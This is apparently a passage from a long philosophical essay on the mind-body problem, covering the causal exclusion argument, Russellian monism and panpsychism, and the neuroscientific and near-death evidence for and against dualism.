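Premise 3 is called the exclusion principle. Kim concluded that mental properties must either be reducible to physical ones or have no physical effects. By 2005 he thought beliefs and desires could be reduced, because we can define them by what they do, but that the felt qualities of experience could not. He accepted that those qualities have no effects.

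Premise 3 may rule out too many causes. A hurricane supervenes on the movements of air and water molecules, and those movements are enough to tear off a roof. The premise then implies that being a hurricane never causes damage, and most philosophers would rather reject the premise than accept that.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, explains what is wrong with it using his well-known example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If someone shows the pigeon a crimson patch, the patch's being crimson is enough to make it peck, but nobody would conclude that the patch's being red was irrelevant. Red is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at scarlet. Yablo's principle is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything the effect needed and nothing more.

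The cook's pain seems to pass this test. If slightly different neurons had realised the same pain, she would still have pulled her hand away, so the exact neural state includes detail that the movement did not need. But Yablo's answer depends on pain being related to its neural state as red is to crimson. He thinks that if mental states merely depended on brain states, they would play no causal role. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that the relation is different. Nothing can be crimson and scarlet all over at once, but there is no obvious reason why one body could not be in two of the states that realise pain at the same time.

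### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reach a similar result without the comparison with colour. They count one property as a cause of another if it makes a difference to it, meaning that in all relevantly similar situations the second is present when the first is present and absent when the first is absent. Suppose a regular dose of 150 milligrams or more of a drug cures a disease and any lower dose fails. A patient who took exactly 150 milligrams recovered because she took at least 150. Taking exactly 150 did not make the difference, since 200 would have worked too.

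They apply this to an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A computer program used the firing rates to predict the target correctly 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate, so the same intention can occur with many detailed neural patterns. If the monkey had not had that exact pattern, it would probably have had another that encoded the same intention, and it would still have reached for the same target. The intention therefore made a difference to the movement, but the exact pattern did not.

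This reverses Kim's conclusion, because here the mental cause excludes the neural one. But in other cases the neural cause could exclude the mental one. If a monkey made a certain movement only when its neurons fired in one exact sequence, that sequence would be the cause, and the intention, which can also occur with other sequences, would not. Scientists then have to find out case by case whether mental properties exclude neural ones or the reverse.

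Kim replied that he meant something stronger by causation, that a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies ask what "produces" could mean. If it means only that the cause is enough for the effect, then taking contraceptive pills causes a man not to get pregnant. Kim could say that a cause must pass on energy, but then, as Tiehen's point about the basal ganglia suggests, even a neural decision might not cause an arm to move.

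The replies to Kim seem to work for intentions, which we can largely define by what they lead to, but pain is harder. The replies assume that the cook's neural state guarantees her pain, so that her pain could not differ unless her neurons did. Physicalists believe this, but they have not explained why that state hurts. The replies therefore show that pain can make a difference if physicalism is true, but not how the way pain feels can make a difference.

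### Can dualists borrow these replies?

In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, List and Stoljar think they can. Most modern dualists hold that pain and its brain state can occur without each other only in worlds with different laws. List and Stoljar doubt that such remote worlds could affect what causes what in ours. If two properties always occur together by law, it is natural to say that both are enough for an effect or that neither is.

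One of their examples is a university whose tenure committee always consists of its most successful professors. When the committee rejects a junior lecturer, the university's decision and the professors' judgement both cause him to lose his job. Yet the decision and the judgement are distinct, since the university might have chosen its committee in another way. Perhaps the pain and the brain state can likewise both cause the cook's hand to move.

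Vaassen, in *Dualism and Exclusion*, accepts the example but denies that it helps dualists. To test whether something made a difference, we consider a situation without it that is otherwise as close as possible to the actual one. Without the university's decision, the professors would probably have voted differently, since a different vote is a smaller change than a different way of running the university. But according to an ordinary dualist, the cook's brain could have been exactly as it was without the pain, given one small exception to the law linking brains to pain. She would still have pulled her hand away, so the pain made no difference.

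Kroedel answers with a dualism in which the laws linking brains to experiences are harder to break than the laws of physics. A situation in which the brain state occurs without the pain is then more remote than one in which neither occurs. This changes the result, because if the pain had not occurred, the brain state would not have occurred either.

| Theory | The closest situation without the pain | Would the hand pull away? |
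|---|---|---|
| Non-reductive physicalism | The brain state is missing too | No |
| Dualism with ordinary linking laws | The brain state is present, and the linking law fails once | Yes |
| Kroedel's dualism | The brain state is missing too | No |

White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, goes further and argues that the linking laws could not have been different. This guarantees the connection between pain and the brain, but it also makes zombies impossible, so a dualist who accepts it gives up one of the main arguments for dualism. Kroedel's version keeps zombies as a very remote possibility. It is hard to find a reason to rank the linking laws above the laws of physics, other than that doing so solves the problem.

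Even if Kroedel is right about what would have happened without the pain, an epiphenomenalist could agree with him and still insist that the neurons alone move the hand. They would then disagree mainly about what to call a cause. A dualist who finds that unsatisfying must either deny causal closure or stop treating experience as an addition to the physical causes. Russellian monists take the second option by placing experience in the inner nature of matter.

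## Is there a position between dualism and physicalism?

Russellian monism is the best-known attempt to combine the strengths of both views. It takes its name from Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of the physical world but not what has that structure. The equations of physics describe how things change, Russell later wrote, but as to what it is that changes, "physics is silent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* divides the view into three claims:

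1. Physics describes only structure and how it changes.
2. Something underlies that structure. A ball rolls because it is round, and an electron likewise has some inner nature that makes it repel other electrons.
3. This inner nature is relevant to consciousness. On most versions, it is either experience or something that makes up experience.

Some philosophers accept that physics describes only structure but deny that anything non-structural underlies it. Russell complained that the things in the world would then "merely be each others' washing", like villagers who all live by doing one another's laundry. This view is odd, but nobody has shown that it is incoherent.

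The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a reason for the third claim in 1928. We know most objects only through instrument readings, but each of us also knows one object, our own brain, from the inside, where we find consciousness. He suggested that the inner nature of other matter might be continuous with consciousness. This generalizes from a single case, and a brain is very unusual matter, but we have no other case to go on.

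In *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019), Philip Goff argues that panpsychism does not conflict with physics. An economic model may consist only of equations, but it does not leave out real labour, because one of its symbols refers to labour. In the same way, Goff thinks, physics does not leave out consciousness, because "mass" refers to a form of consciousness.

### Satisfying both arguments

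The zombie argument seems to refute physicalism, and the causal argument seems to refute dualism. Chalmers (2013) argues in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* that Russellian monism can accept what is right in each.

The full zombie argument leaves room for Russellian monism, because people imagine a zombie as a copy of a person's physical structure, but not of the unknown inner nature of the person's matter. Russellian monists think a copy that included this inner nature would be conscious, so in their view the argument shows at most that structure is not enough for experience.

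The answer to the causal argument has two steps. First, the particles in a cook's nerves attract and repel one another because of their inner natures. Second, if those inner natures together make up her pain, the pain moves her hand just as a billiard ball moves another ball because its particles do. Physicists will find no gap in the sequence, and there is no second cause. Both steps are necessary. If the inner natures merely produced her pain as something additional, it would face the same problems as pain does in dualism.

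Robert Howell objects that a different inner nature could have made electrons repel one another in exactly the same way, so inner natures are "just along for the causal ride". This seems too strong. A stone bridge could have been built of steel, but the stone still holds up the traffic. But Howell's point revives a problem that David Lewis raised for dualists. With different inner natures in her nerves, the cook might have felt something else, or nothing, and still pulled her hand away. Her pain moves her hand, but the fact that it hurts seems to make no difference to whether her hand moves.

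Some Russellian monists, including Mørch, reply that an inner nature could not have behaved differently. This is plausible for pain, which seems by its nature to make creatures avoid it, but it is much less clear what feeling would have to make electrons repel one another with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. These philosophers also cannot add that only one inner nature could fill each role, because structure would then guarantee experience and zombies would be impossible.

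### Versions of the view

Russellian monists disagree about what the inner nature is.

| Version | Inner nature of matter | Is experience basic? |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | Very simple experiences had by things such as electrons | Yes |
| Cosmopsychism, a form of panpsychism | Experience had by the universe as a whole | Yes |
| Panprotopsychism | Properties that are not experiences but together make them up | No |
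| Panqualityism, a form of panprotopsychism | Qualities such as redness, which can exist without anyone being aware of them | No |

Chalmers defines panpsychism as the claim that some fundamental physical entities are conscious. Panpsychists can accept this without thinking that rocks or the Eiffel Tower have minds. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be far simpler than an experience of red.

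Whether Russellian monism is a kind of physicalism depends partly on what "physical" means. It counts as physicalism if the word covers both the structure that physics describes and whatever has that structure, but not if it covers only the structure and whatever the structure guarantees. Chalmers considers the choice between these definitions largely verbal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism*, Galen Strawson defines "physical" broadly enough to call his own panpsychism physicalism.

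Amy Kind objects that settling the terminology leaves open the important question of whether experience is a basic feature of the world. Panpsychists agree with dualists that it is, and panprotopsychists agree with physicalists that it is not. This seems right. Panpsychism is close to property dualism, except that its extra properties act as physical causes. Panprotopsychism is close to a form of physicalism on which we don't yet know all the physical facts.

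### The combination problem

If electrons have experiences, how do trillions of them add up to one person's experience? William James put the difficulty vividly in 1890. Give each of twelve men one word of a sentence, stand them close together, and let each think hard about his word. Nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, turns this into an argument, which in simplified form runs:

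1. If panpsychism is true and human experience consists of simpler experiences, then the existence of many tiny subjects guarantees the existence of a further subject, such as the cook.
2. The existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of a further one.
3. So human experience does not consist of simpler experiences in the way panpsychists claim.

The argument for premise 2 is that we can conceive of every tiny subject in the cook's brain having its experience without anyone having the cook's experience. A panpsychist who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable can't easily dismiss this argument.

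There are two related problems. Physics has only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, so there should be only a few basic kinds of experience, yet people experience a huge range of colours, sounds and smells. Experience also seems to be structured differently from the brain. A clear sky looks like one smooth expanse of blue, while the brain activity behind it occurs in many separate cells. Chalmers thinks this mismatch is among the more powerful objections.

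Goff has suggested that a special relation combines small subjects into a larger one, and that physicists know this relation only from the outside, perhaps as a spatial relation. One candidate is co-consciousness, the relation bundle theorists use to unite a person's experiences. But everything is spatially related to everything else. If co-consciousness passes from one particle to the next, the whole universe is a single subject. If it doesn't, there are far too many small subjects and no obvious way for them to form a human subject.

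William Seager suggests that small subjects stop existing when they fuse into a large one, as two entangled quantum particles arguably become a single system. Brains would then need large and stable entangled states, which Tegmark's calculations make unlikely. Cosmopsychists start with one universal subject instead, but they have to explain how it divides into separate people, which Chalmers thinks is just as hard as explaining how small subjects combine.

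Other panpsychists point out that introspection may not reveal the parts of an experience. A taste can seem simple even when it is a mixture of sweet, sour and salty. This weakens the objection that we never notice tiny experiences, but it doesn't explain how they combine.

Panqualityists don't have to explain how small subjects combine into larger ones, because they don't think that particles are subjects. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Sam Coleman argues that this makes panqualityism much better placed to solve the combination problem. Panqualityists still have to explain how anyone becomes aware of the qualities. Coleman analyses awareness by its causal role, but Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the same qualities and causal roles without any awareness.

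Other panprotopsychists can say that we know too little about the ingredients of experience to conceive of those ingredients existing without experience. This reply is consistent, but much the same as Stoljar's defence of physicalism. Goff, who is a panpsychist, told Scientific American that the combination problem is "the serious challenge" for panpsychists, and no solution has won wide support.

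### Goff and Veit

In 2026 Goff and the philosopher Walter Veit debated whether science alone can explain consciousness. Goff had argued in *Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?* that it can't. Before scientists studied lightning, nobody knew what it was, so once they had explained what it does, nothing was left to explain. Pain is different, he argues, because we know how it feels before we do any science. He also uses a version of Mary's story in which the scientist is blind from birth. Goff thinks that physical science explains what things do, and that why something feels a certain way is another question. He suggests that expecting science to answer it because of its past successes is like expecting telescopes to be brilliant at pure mathematics. He does think we need science to find out which experiences go with which brain activity.

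Veit published a reply in February, and he and Goff argued in the comments for five days. Veit wrote that a blind neuroscientist could learn something about seeing colour, just as bat researchers understand better than most of us what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn the structure of colour experience but asked whether she would know the quality of red.

Veit's stronger argument is a dilemma. If science never reveals the intrinsic nature of anything, then it hasn't really explained water or lightning either. If it sometimes does, there is no obvious reason why consciousness should be an exception. Goff can reply that science does leave out the intrinsic nature of water, but that this matters only for consciousness, because there we already know something that the science omits. The dispute is then still about whether having an experience reveals its nature. Goff finds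 it "extremely implausible" that our concept of how pain feels is a concept of what pain does, or that it fails to reveal what pain is.

In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) argues that biologists should study consciousness as they study eyes or immune systems, by asking what it is for and how it evolved. He proposes that it helps animals make difficult trade-offs. A hungry animal near a predator has to weigh food against danger, and feelings let it compare the two on a common scale. A commenter objected that this explains why feelings spread but takes their existence for granted. The objection fails if feeling is simply this kind of weighing, but explaining why the weighing evolved does not show that the two are the same.

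Veit also doubts that panpsychism explains anything. *Is consciousness everywhere?* (Veit, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Goff assured Daniel Dennett that panpsychists could accept all his evolutionary explanations and merely add an intrinsic nature. Dennett asked if there was grant money for this. When Goff said there was, Dennett replied that it sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!" Dennett had a point, since panpsychism makes no new predictions. But physicalists don't predict anything that Goff denies either, so experiments can't decide between the two views, and physicalism's advantage is its simplicity. Another philosopher, writing as footnotes2plato in *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial*, adds that inferring what exists from a successful scientific model is always a philosophical step.

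Veit's comparison of panpsychism with creationism is unfair, because creationists reject the findings of biology and Goff accepts them. Veit (2026) concludes in *My Debate With Philip Goff* that neither he nor Goff really won.

### Strong emergence

Strong emergentists think that experience arises when matter is organised in a certain way, but that the physical facts and the laws of physics don't guarantee it. They think an extra basic law links the organisation to the experience. This avoids the combination problem, because on this view a human subject is something new and not a sum of smaller subjects.

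In the 1920s, emergentists such as C. D. Broad thought that chemical compounds, like consciousness, had emergent properties. Physicists soon explained chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, so chemistry stopped being a good example of emergence. Emergentists can reply that chemical bonds are a matter of structure, while experience is not.

Strong emergence is a kind of dualism. Some people think of it as a moderate physicalism because it says that minds depend on matter, but property dualists also think this, and they attribute the dependence to extra laws. If what emerges is a new subject that persists through time, as William Hasker believes, the view is close to substance dualism. An emergentist who wants experiences to move bodies must also give up causal closure and, as Carroll demands, say how the equations for particles change inside a brain.

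### Hylomorphism

Hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form, is Aristotle's view that a physical thing consists of both. A bronze statue, for example, consists of bronze and a shape. The soul is the form of a living body, meaning the organisation and capacities that make it alive, so even plants have souls. Aristotle thought we no more need to ask whether soul and body are one than whether a piece of wax and its shape are one. Elisabeth's question about how a soul could push a body doesn't arise in the same way, since a shape doesn't push the wax.

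Feser (2022), in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, agrees with Goff that Galileo and other early modern thinkers left too much out of their picture of matter, but calls Goff's step from there to panpsychism "a gigantic non sequitur". That criticism seems fair, since matter might have an inner nature that has nothing to do with experience.

Whether hylomorphism is a kind of dualism depends on what a form does:

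- If a form is only the way a body's parts work together, the view is close to functionalism, and a physicalist can accept it.
- If a form gives a body powers that its particles and their arrangement don't account for, the view is a version of strong emergence.
- Thomas Aquinas held that the human soul can exist after the body dies, though he thought that such a soul is not a complete person. A form that can exist by itself is a substance in the first sense, so his view is partly dualist.

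Many followers of Aquinas would reject these options because they deny that a living body consists of independent particles. On their view, an electron in a person is an aspect of the person, not a separate thing with its own nature. This would be neither dualism nor physicalism as we usually understand them. But if being part of a living whole changed how electrons behave, physicists should be able to detect the difference, and they have found none. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how the body's form could help explain why the body feels anything.

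## What does the evidence from injury, stimulation and cardiac arrest show?

Medical evidence tests the two views more directly than the arguments so far, most of which start from concepts or physics. If the mind is a separate thing, some of its abilities might survive when the brain fails. If experience is a process in the brain, damaging the brain, drugging it or depriving it of oxygen should be able to change any part of a person's mental life, including reasoning and choice.

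### Losing colour

Some people lose colour vision although nothing is wrong with their eyes. This condition, cerebral achromatopsia, almost always follows damage to a fairly narrow region on the underside of the cortex on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, patients say everything looks grey, though they often see brightness normally. Damage on one side removes colour from only half of the visual field, and the patient may not notice. An examiner can reveal the loss by moving a coloured object across the middle of the patient's view, because its colour stands out as it enters the healthy half.

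Strokes rarely impair colour vision alone. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites a review of 83 people with impaired colour vision after brain damage, of whom 88 percent also had blind areas and 72 percent had trouble recognising faces. But *A Case of Acquired Cerebral Achromatopsia Secondary to Posterior Cerebral Artery Stroke* (Selim, Cichowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient whose only complaint was the loss of colour. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about a painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident in 1986 and could no longer imagine colours or dream in them, though other patients with achromatopsia can still imagine colours.

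Colour experience clearly depends on particular brain tissue, but this is less of a problem for dualists than it may seem. Descartes thought people need the brain to perceive and imagine, but that it is of no use in pure understanding, so he would have expected that a stroke could take away colour vision. Evidence against his view would have to come from injuries that affect reasoning or the will.

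There are many such injuries. Damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, can leave people unable to do simple arithmetic while they still speak fairly well. In *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain*, Freeman (2026) describes a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had damage to the prefrontal cortex. The patient could reason and hold a conversation, but spent hours trying to choose between two appointment times. Freeman explains that the injury had disrupted the emotional signals that normally give options their value. This difficulty with choosing is hard to describe as a fault in the senses or the muscles.

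### Stimulating the awake brain

W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* reports that in 1874 a Cincinnati doctor, Roberts Bartholow, put needles into a conscious woman's exposed brain and passed a current through them, which made muscles on the opposite side of her body contract. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield later used stimulation to guide epilepsy surgery. The brain does not feel pain, so his patients could stay awake under local anaesthetic and tell him what they noticed. When he stimulated the motor cortex, a hand might move, and the patient would say that Penfield had done it. When he stimulated the temporal lobes of 520 patients, 40 reported something like a memory or a scene, such as hearing a familiar piece of music.

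Penfield never found a place in the brain where electrical stimulation made someone believe or decide something. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that he had struggled throughout his career to prove that the brain accounts for the mind, and he ended up leaning towards dualism. Mind Matters (2020), a website that argues for dualism, describes him as a physicalist who became a passionate dualist. Egnor (2025), also a neurosurgeon, thinks Penfield's results show that the intellect and will are immaterial powers of the soul.

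Penfield's results don't demonstrate that the soul makes decisions. His stimulation also never made a patient tie a shoelace, and nobody concludes from this that the soul plans the finger movements. An electrode excites or disrupts a small patch of tissue, while a decision may require a coordinated pattern across many areas. Most physicalists would expect Penfield's failure to produce decisions, just as Egnor would.

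Later experiments came closer to producing acts of will. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. The effects depended on the place and the strength of the current:

| Area stimulated | What the patient felt | What the body did |
|---|---|---|
| Right parietal cortex | A strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot | Nothing |
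| Left parietal cortex | An intention to move the lips and talk | Nothing |
| Either parietal area, stronger current | A belief that the movement had happened | Nothing, even in recordings from the muscles |
| Premotor cortex | No movement, which patients firmly denied making | The mouth or a limb moved |

The experiment therefore produced a felt intention to move without movement, and movement without a felt intention. The Psychologist notes that stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, in the frontal lobe, can also produce an urge to move.

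The sample was small. According to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, only four of the patients received parietal stimulation, and one of these had a tumour near the site that might have reorganised the cortex. In the paper's own experiment, magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex of healthy people produced no sensation of movement. However, the stimulation was shorter than the patients' and mostly in a different place, and the experiment tested whether people felt a movement, not whether they wanted to make one.

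National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presents the 2009 results as a challenge to Descartes. The results do challenge the claim that stimulation can't affect the will, although Egnor could reply that an urge is not a decision, since people often resist urges. But interactionists already think the body acts on the mind, so they can accept that a current might cause a desire. Even Cucu, who thinks a mind starts voluntary movements, could accept every result in the table.

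Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed person whose brain implant triggered hand movements by electrically stimulating the muscles. Neurons in the motor cortex began to fire at about the moment the person felt the intention to move. The study involved only one person, and a dualist who believes that laws link brains to experiences would expect this result as much as a physicalist would.

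### Anaesthesia

Elisabeth asked Descartes how a vapour could take away the soul's power to reason. Anaesthetists now use drugs to take away that power in millions of people every year. The natural dualist answer is that the drug disconnects the mind from the body without switching the mind off.

Some drugs do seem to work like this. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues made 18 volunteers unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine, six people to each drug. After waking, the ketamine group described long, vivid dreams, and the other two groups reported no experiences. The researchers had also sent a magnetic pulse into each volunteer's brain and measured how complex the electrical response was. The response stayed complex under ketamine, as it is in waking people, and became simple under the other two drugs. The volunteers were equally cut off from the world, so the state of their brains,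 not disconnection, explains why only some of them had experiences to report.

A dualist can reasonably object that the mind kept going under propofol and the volunteers merely forgot. Anaesthetists sometimes put a cuff around a patient's forearm before giving a muscle relaxant, so that the drug can't reach the hand. When Robert Sanders and colleagues did this with 260 patients, 12 squeezed a hand on command after the anaesthetic had apparently put them under. Patients usually remember nothing of this, so a lack of memory doesn't prove that there was no experience. But if the mind can't remember without the brain's help, then memory also depends on the brain.

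### Awareness during cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain's electrical activity normally fades within seconds. Some survivors still describe near-death experiences, which often include a feeling of peace, a bright light, dead relatives or the sense of looking down at their own body. If someone accurately saw the room from the ceiling while their brain was inactive, that would be strong evidence for some form of dualism. Researchers have therefore hidden pictures where only a person near the ceiling could see them.

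Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE*, put up about 1,000 shelves with such pictures in 15 hospitals and recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 330 patients who survived, 140 gave a first interview and 101 completed a second. Nine had experiences that met the researchers' criteria for a near-death experience, and two of these recalled seeing and hearing events during their resuscitation. Both arrests happened in places without shelves, as did 78 percent of all the arrests in the study, so neither patient could have identified a picture.

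One of the two, a 57-year-old man, described looking down from a corner of the room. He recalled an automated voice saying "shock the patient" and a bald, heavily built man in blue. Medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with such a voice, and Parnia and colleagues estimated that he could have been aware for up to three minutes. This is the best case in the study, but it has ordinary explanations. He had been talking to a nurse just before he lost consciousness, he could have heard the voice without seeing anything, and he met the man in blue the next day. He also said he didn't know whether the voice was real.

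In the follow-up, AWARE-II, published in 2023, staff placed a tablet displaying a picture above the patient and played the names of three fruits through headphones. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six of those eleven reported near-death experiences. Nobody identified the picture. One person identified the fruits, according to the published abstract, although Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* says that nobody did.

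The same team then tried a more controlled setting, heart and lung operations in which surgeons cool the body to about 20 °C and stop the circulation completely. Ross, Jan and colleagues played the fruit names to patients during such operations and interviewed 35 of them afterwards (*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, 2025). None remembered the words or the picture. When asked to name any three fruits, three patients said apple, pear and banana, the names that had been played. Ross and colleagues suggest that these patients may have learned the words unconsciously, but these are among the first fruits that many people would think of, and the study had no comparison group that had heard different ones.

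Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*, make the much bolder claim that they have evidence consciousness can operate beyond the body. They report on 142 survivors of cardiac arrest in 13 hospitals in Britain and Spain. A quantum computer determined which sounds, such as birdsong or rain, a laptop played during each resuscitation. Patients recalled the sounds better than chance only when the computer's quantum bits had been entangled.

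The design has a serious problem, because patients might simply have heard the sounds. The laptop played them aloud in the room from two minutes into the arrest, while staff were trying to resuscitate the patient, and chest compressions send some blood to the brain. Entanglement among the bits that selected a sound would not change the sound that reached the patient's ears, so it is hard to see why it should affect memory. The hospitals are also anonymous, which makes the result difficult to check. The finding would need independent replication with inaudible targets before it could count for much.

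### What happens in a dying brain?

It is doubtful that the brain is inactive throughout a cardiac arrest. According to *Lapses of the Heart*, some areas may have no blood flow while others have a little, or even more than usual, which could allow patches of activity. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* reports that AWARE-II detected organised brain waves in some patients as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. In 2023 Jimo Borjigin's group at the University of Michigan described four comatose patients whose doctors had withdrawn ventilator support. Two had a surge of fast, coordinated brain activity as they died, but they could not be asked whether they had experienced anything.

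In Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* (2026), the neuroscientist Charlotte Martial described recordings from 180 patients in a hospital's resuscitation room, 12 of whom later reported near-death experiences. In her preliminary, unpublished results, those 12 had more complex brain activity than the others. If this holds up, it fits Sarasso's finding and suggests that near-death experiences happen in unusually active brains. Martial also found that memories changed within weeks. Someone might not mention an out-of-body experience when they wake but report one two months later.

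People may not need to be dying to have a near-death experience. GIGA's *Publication in NeuroImage* describes an experiment in which volunteers fainted in a laboratory, and more than a third reported memories that met the criteria for near-death experiences. The psychiatrist Bruce Greyson and his colleague Marieta Pehlivanova are not convinced by brain-based explanations. In The Washington Post's *When patients see the line between life and death*, they say that the illusions produced by brain stimulation are nothing like the visions of dead people that survivors describe. They have a point about the details, since nobody has produced a full near-death experience with an electrode, but the difficulty of explaining a vivid experience does not show that it happened without a brain.

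Another puzzle is that some people with severe dementia, who have not recognised their families for years, reportedly start talking normally and then die within hours or days. Alexander Batthyány and Greyson collected 124 cases of unexpected lucidity in dementia, and in more than 80 percent of them witnesses described a complete return of memory and speech. These are recollections by relatives and carers, who would be unlikely to write in about a patient who didn't improve, so they provide little evidence of how common such episodes are.

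If reports of lucidity shortly before death are accurate, dementia sometimes blocks memories without destroying them. Some dualists see this lucidity as the mind escaping from a damaged brain. But the person speaks with that brain, so it must have recovered enough to control speech, and whatever restored speech might have restored memory too. Even if the brain receives the mind as a radio receives a signal, we would not normally expect a damaged receiver to recover just before death.

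### The brain as a receiver

Dualists' most popular reply to evidence from brain damage is to compare the brain to a radio. If someone removes a part from a radio, the music stops, but the radio didn't compose it. *Theories of Non-local Consciousness* (2024) reviews eleven theories on which consciousness is not confined to the brain. William James gave a classic statement of the general idea in 1898. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but distinguished functions that produce something, as a kettle produces steam, from functions that transmit it, as coloured glass transmits light. The fact that thought depends on the brain doesn't settle which kind of function it is.

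James was right about that. But the details of the dependence can still be evidence, because a damaged instrument fails in particular ways. A damaged radio may crackle or go silent, but it doesn't change the plot of a play. A pianist at a broken piano can still remember the tune and knows that the piano is broken. If the brain were this kind of instrument, people with brain damage would stay lucid but be unable to show it. That does happen to some patients, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. Yet brain damage also changes what people want, what they can work out and whether they realise that anything is wrong with them.

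A dualist can suggest instead that the brain shapes consciousness as coloured glass changes the light passing through it, so that every feature of a person's mental life depends on the brain. This version fits all the evidence from injury, but only because it now makes the same predictions as the view that the brain produces consciousness. It also leaves unclear what consciousness is like without the brain, and so which part of a person is supposed to exist outside it.

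### When does a correlation favour one side?

Evidence favours one theory over another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it favours the first. The probabilities below are only illustrative. In the "independent soul" theory, the soul uses the brain to perceive and move but reasons and chooses by itself, roughly as Descartes believed.

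| Finding | Physicalism | Independent soul | Property dualism with fixed laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke takes away colour vision | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Brain damage impairs choice and reasoning | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| A patient who reports floating picks the hidden picture out of ten | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking physicalism and the independent soul are equally likely, and considers only these two. The stroke makes no difference, because its probability is 0.95 on both views. Damage to reasoning is about three times as likely on physicalism (0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 3.2), so the probability of physicalism rises from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76 percent. A second patient with the same kind of damage would add little evidence, because anyone who has seen the first will expect the same result.

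If a patient correctly picked the hidden picture, the result would favour the soul by five to one, because a guess succeeds one time in ten and a floating soul has an even chance in the table. The odds of 3.2 to 1 for physicalism would become about 1.6 to 1 against it, and the probability of the soul would be 61 percent. In practice, researchers would first have to rule out that somebody had told the patient about the picture. The AWARE experiments were worth doing because a hit would shift the odds this much. Their failure to find one means little, because a miss counts against the soul only if the patient seemed to be somewhere from which the picture was visible.

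The result depends heavily on the 0.30. A dualist who thinks that an embodied soul needs the brain for all its thinking might use 0.90 instead, and the evidence would then give physicalism almost no support. Hasker could reasonably do this because he thinks the brain generates the soul and the soul depends on it, but Descartes could not, because he had already said that pure understanding doesn't need the brain. The evidence is therefore a serious problem for traditional substance dualism, but much less of a problem for versions that make the soul depend on the brain.

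This evidence doesn't count against property dualism with fixed laws, which predicts that every injury, drug or electrode that changes the brain in the relevant way will change experience too. That is why the second and fourth columns of the table are identical. Physicalists who cite brain damage against Chalmers are attacking a view he doesn't hold. They need a different argument, such as the argument from simplicity or the causal argument.

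### What brain research can settle

Neuroscientists still disagree about which brain activity matters for consciousness. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a field in "uneasy stasis". They cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found only 15 percent of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory. Only 7 percent of experiments tested more than one theory.

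Some researchers now design experiments with their opponents. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The results from 256 volunteers conflicted with predictions of both theories. Areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised, though integrated information theory had predicted they would. Global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the cortex when a picture disappeared, but this burst was mostly absent.

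Experiments like this can gradually show which brain activity goes with which experience, and better ways of stimulating the brain can show which activity is enough to produce it. Freeman is developing focused ultrasound for this purpose. Such work has medical uses even if philosophers never agree. In 2024 researchers reported on 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. In about a quarter of them, scans or electrical recordings showed brain activity indicating that they were following the commands.

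It is much harder to see how an experiment could show whether the activity *is* the experience or only produces it through a law of nature. Scientists learn about other people's experiences from what those people say and do, and if causal closure is true, a person's zombie duplicate would say and do the same things.

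## What does it mean to say that the mind is a function?

Brain research may one day show exactly which neural activity goes with pain in human beings, but that would still leave open what makes the activity pain. Functionalists think it is what the activity does, rather than its chemistry or the type of cell involved. They classify mental states in much the same way that biologists count very different organs as hearts because they all pump blood.

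### A definition of pain

In simple terms, a functionalist might define pain as the state that damage to the body usually causes, and that usually causes distress, attempts to protect the damaged part, and the belief that something is wrong with the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a similar definition, which it describes as simplistic. On this view, any creature with a state that has these causes and effects can be in pain, whatever its body is made of.

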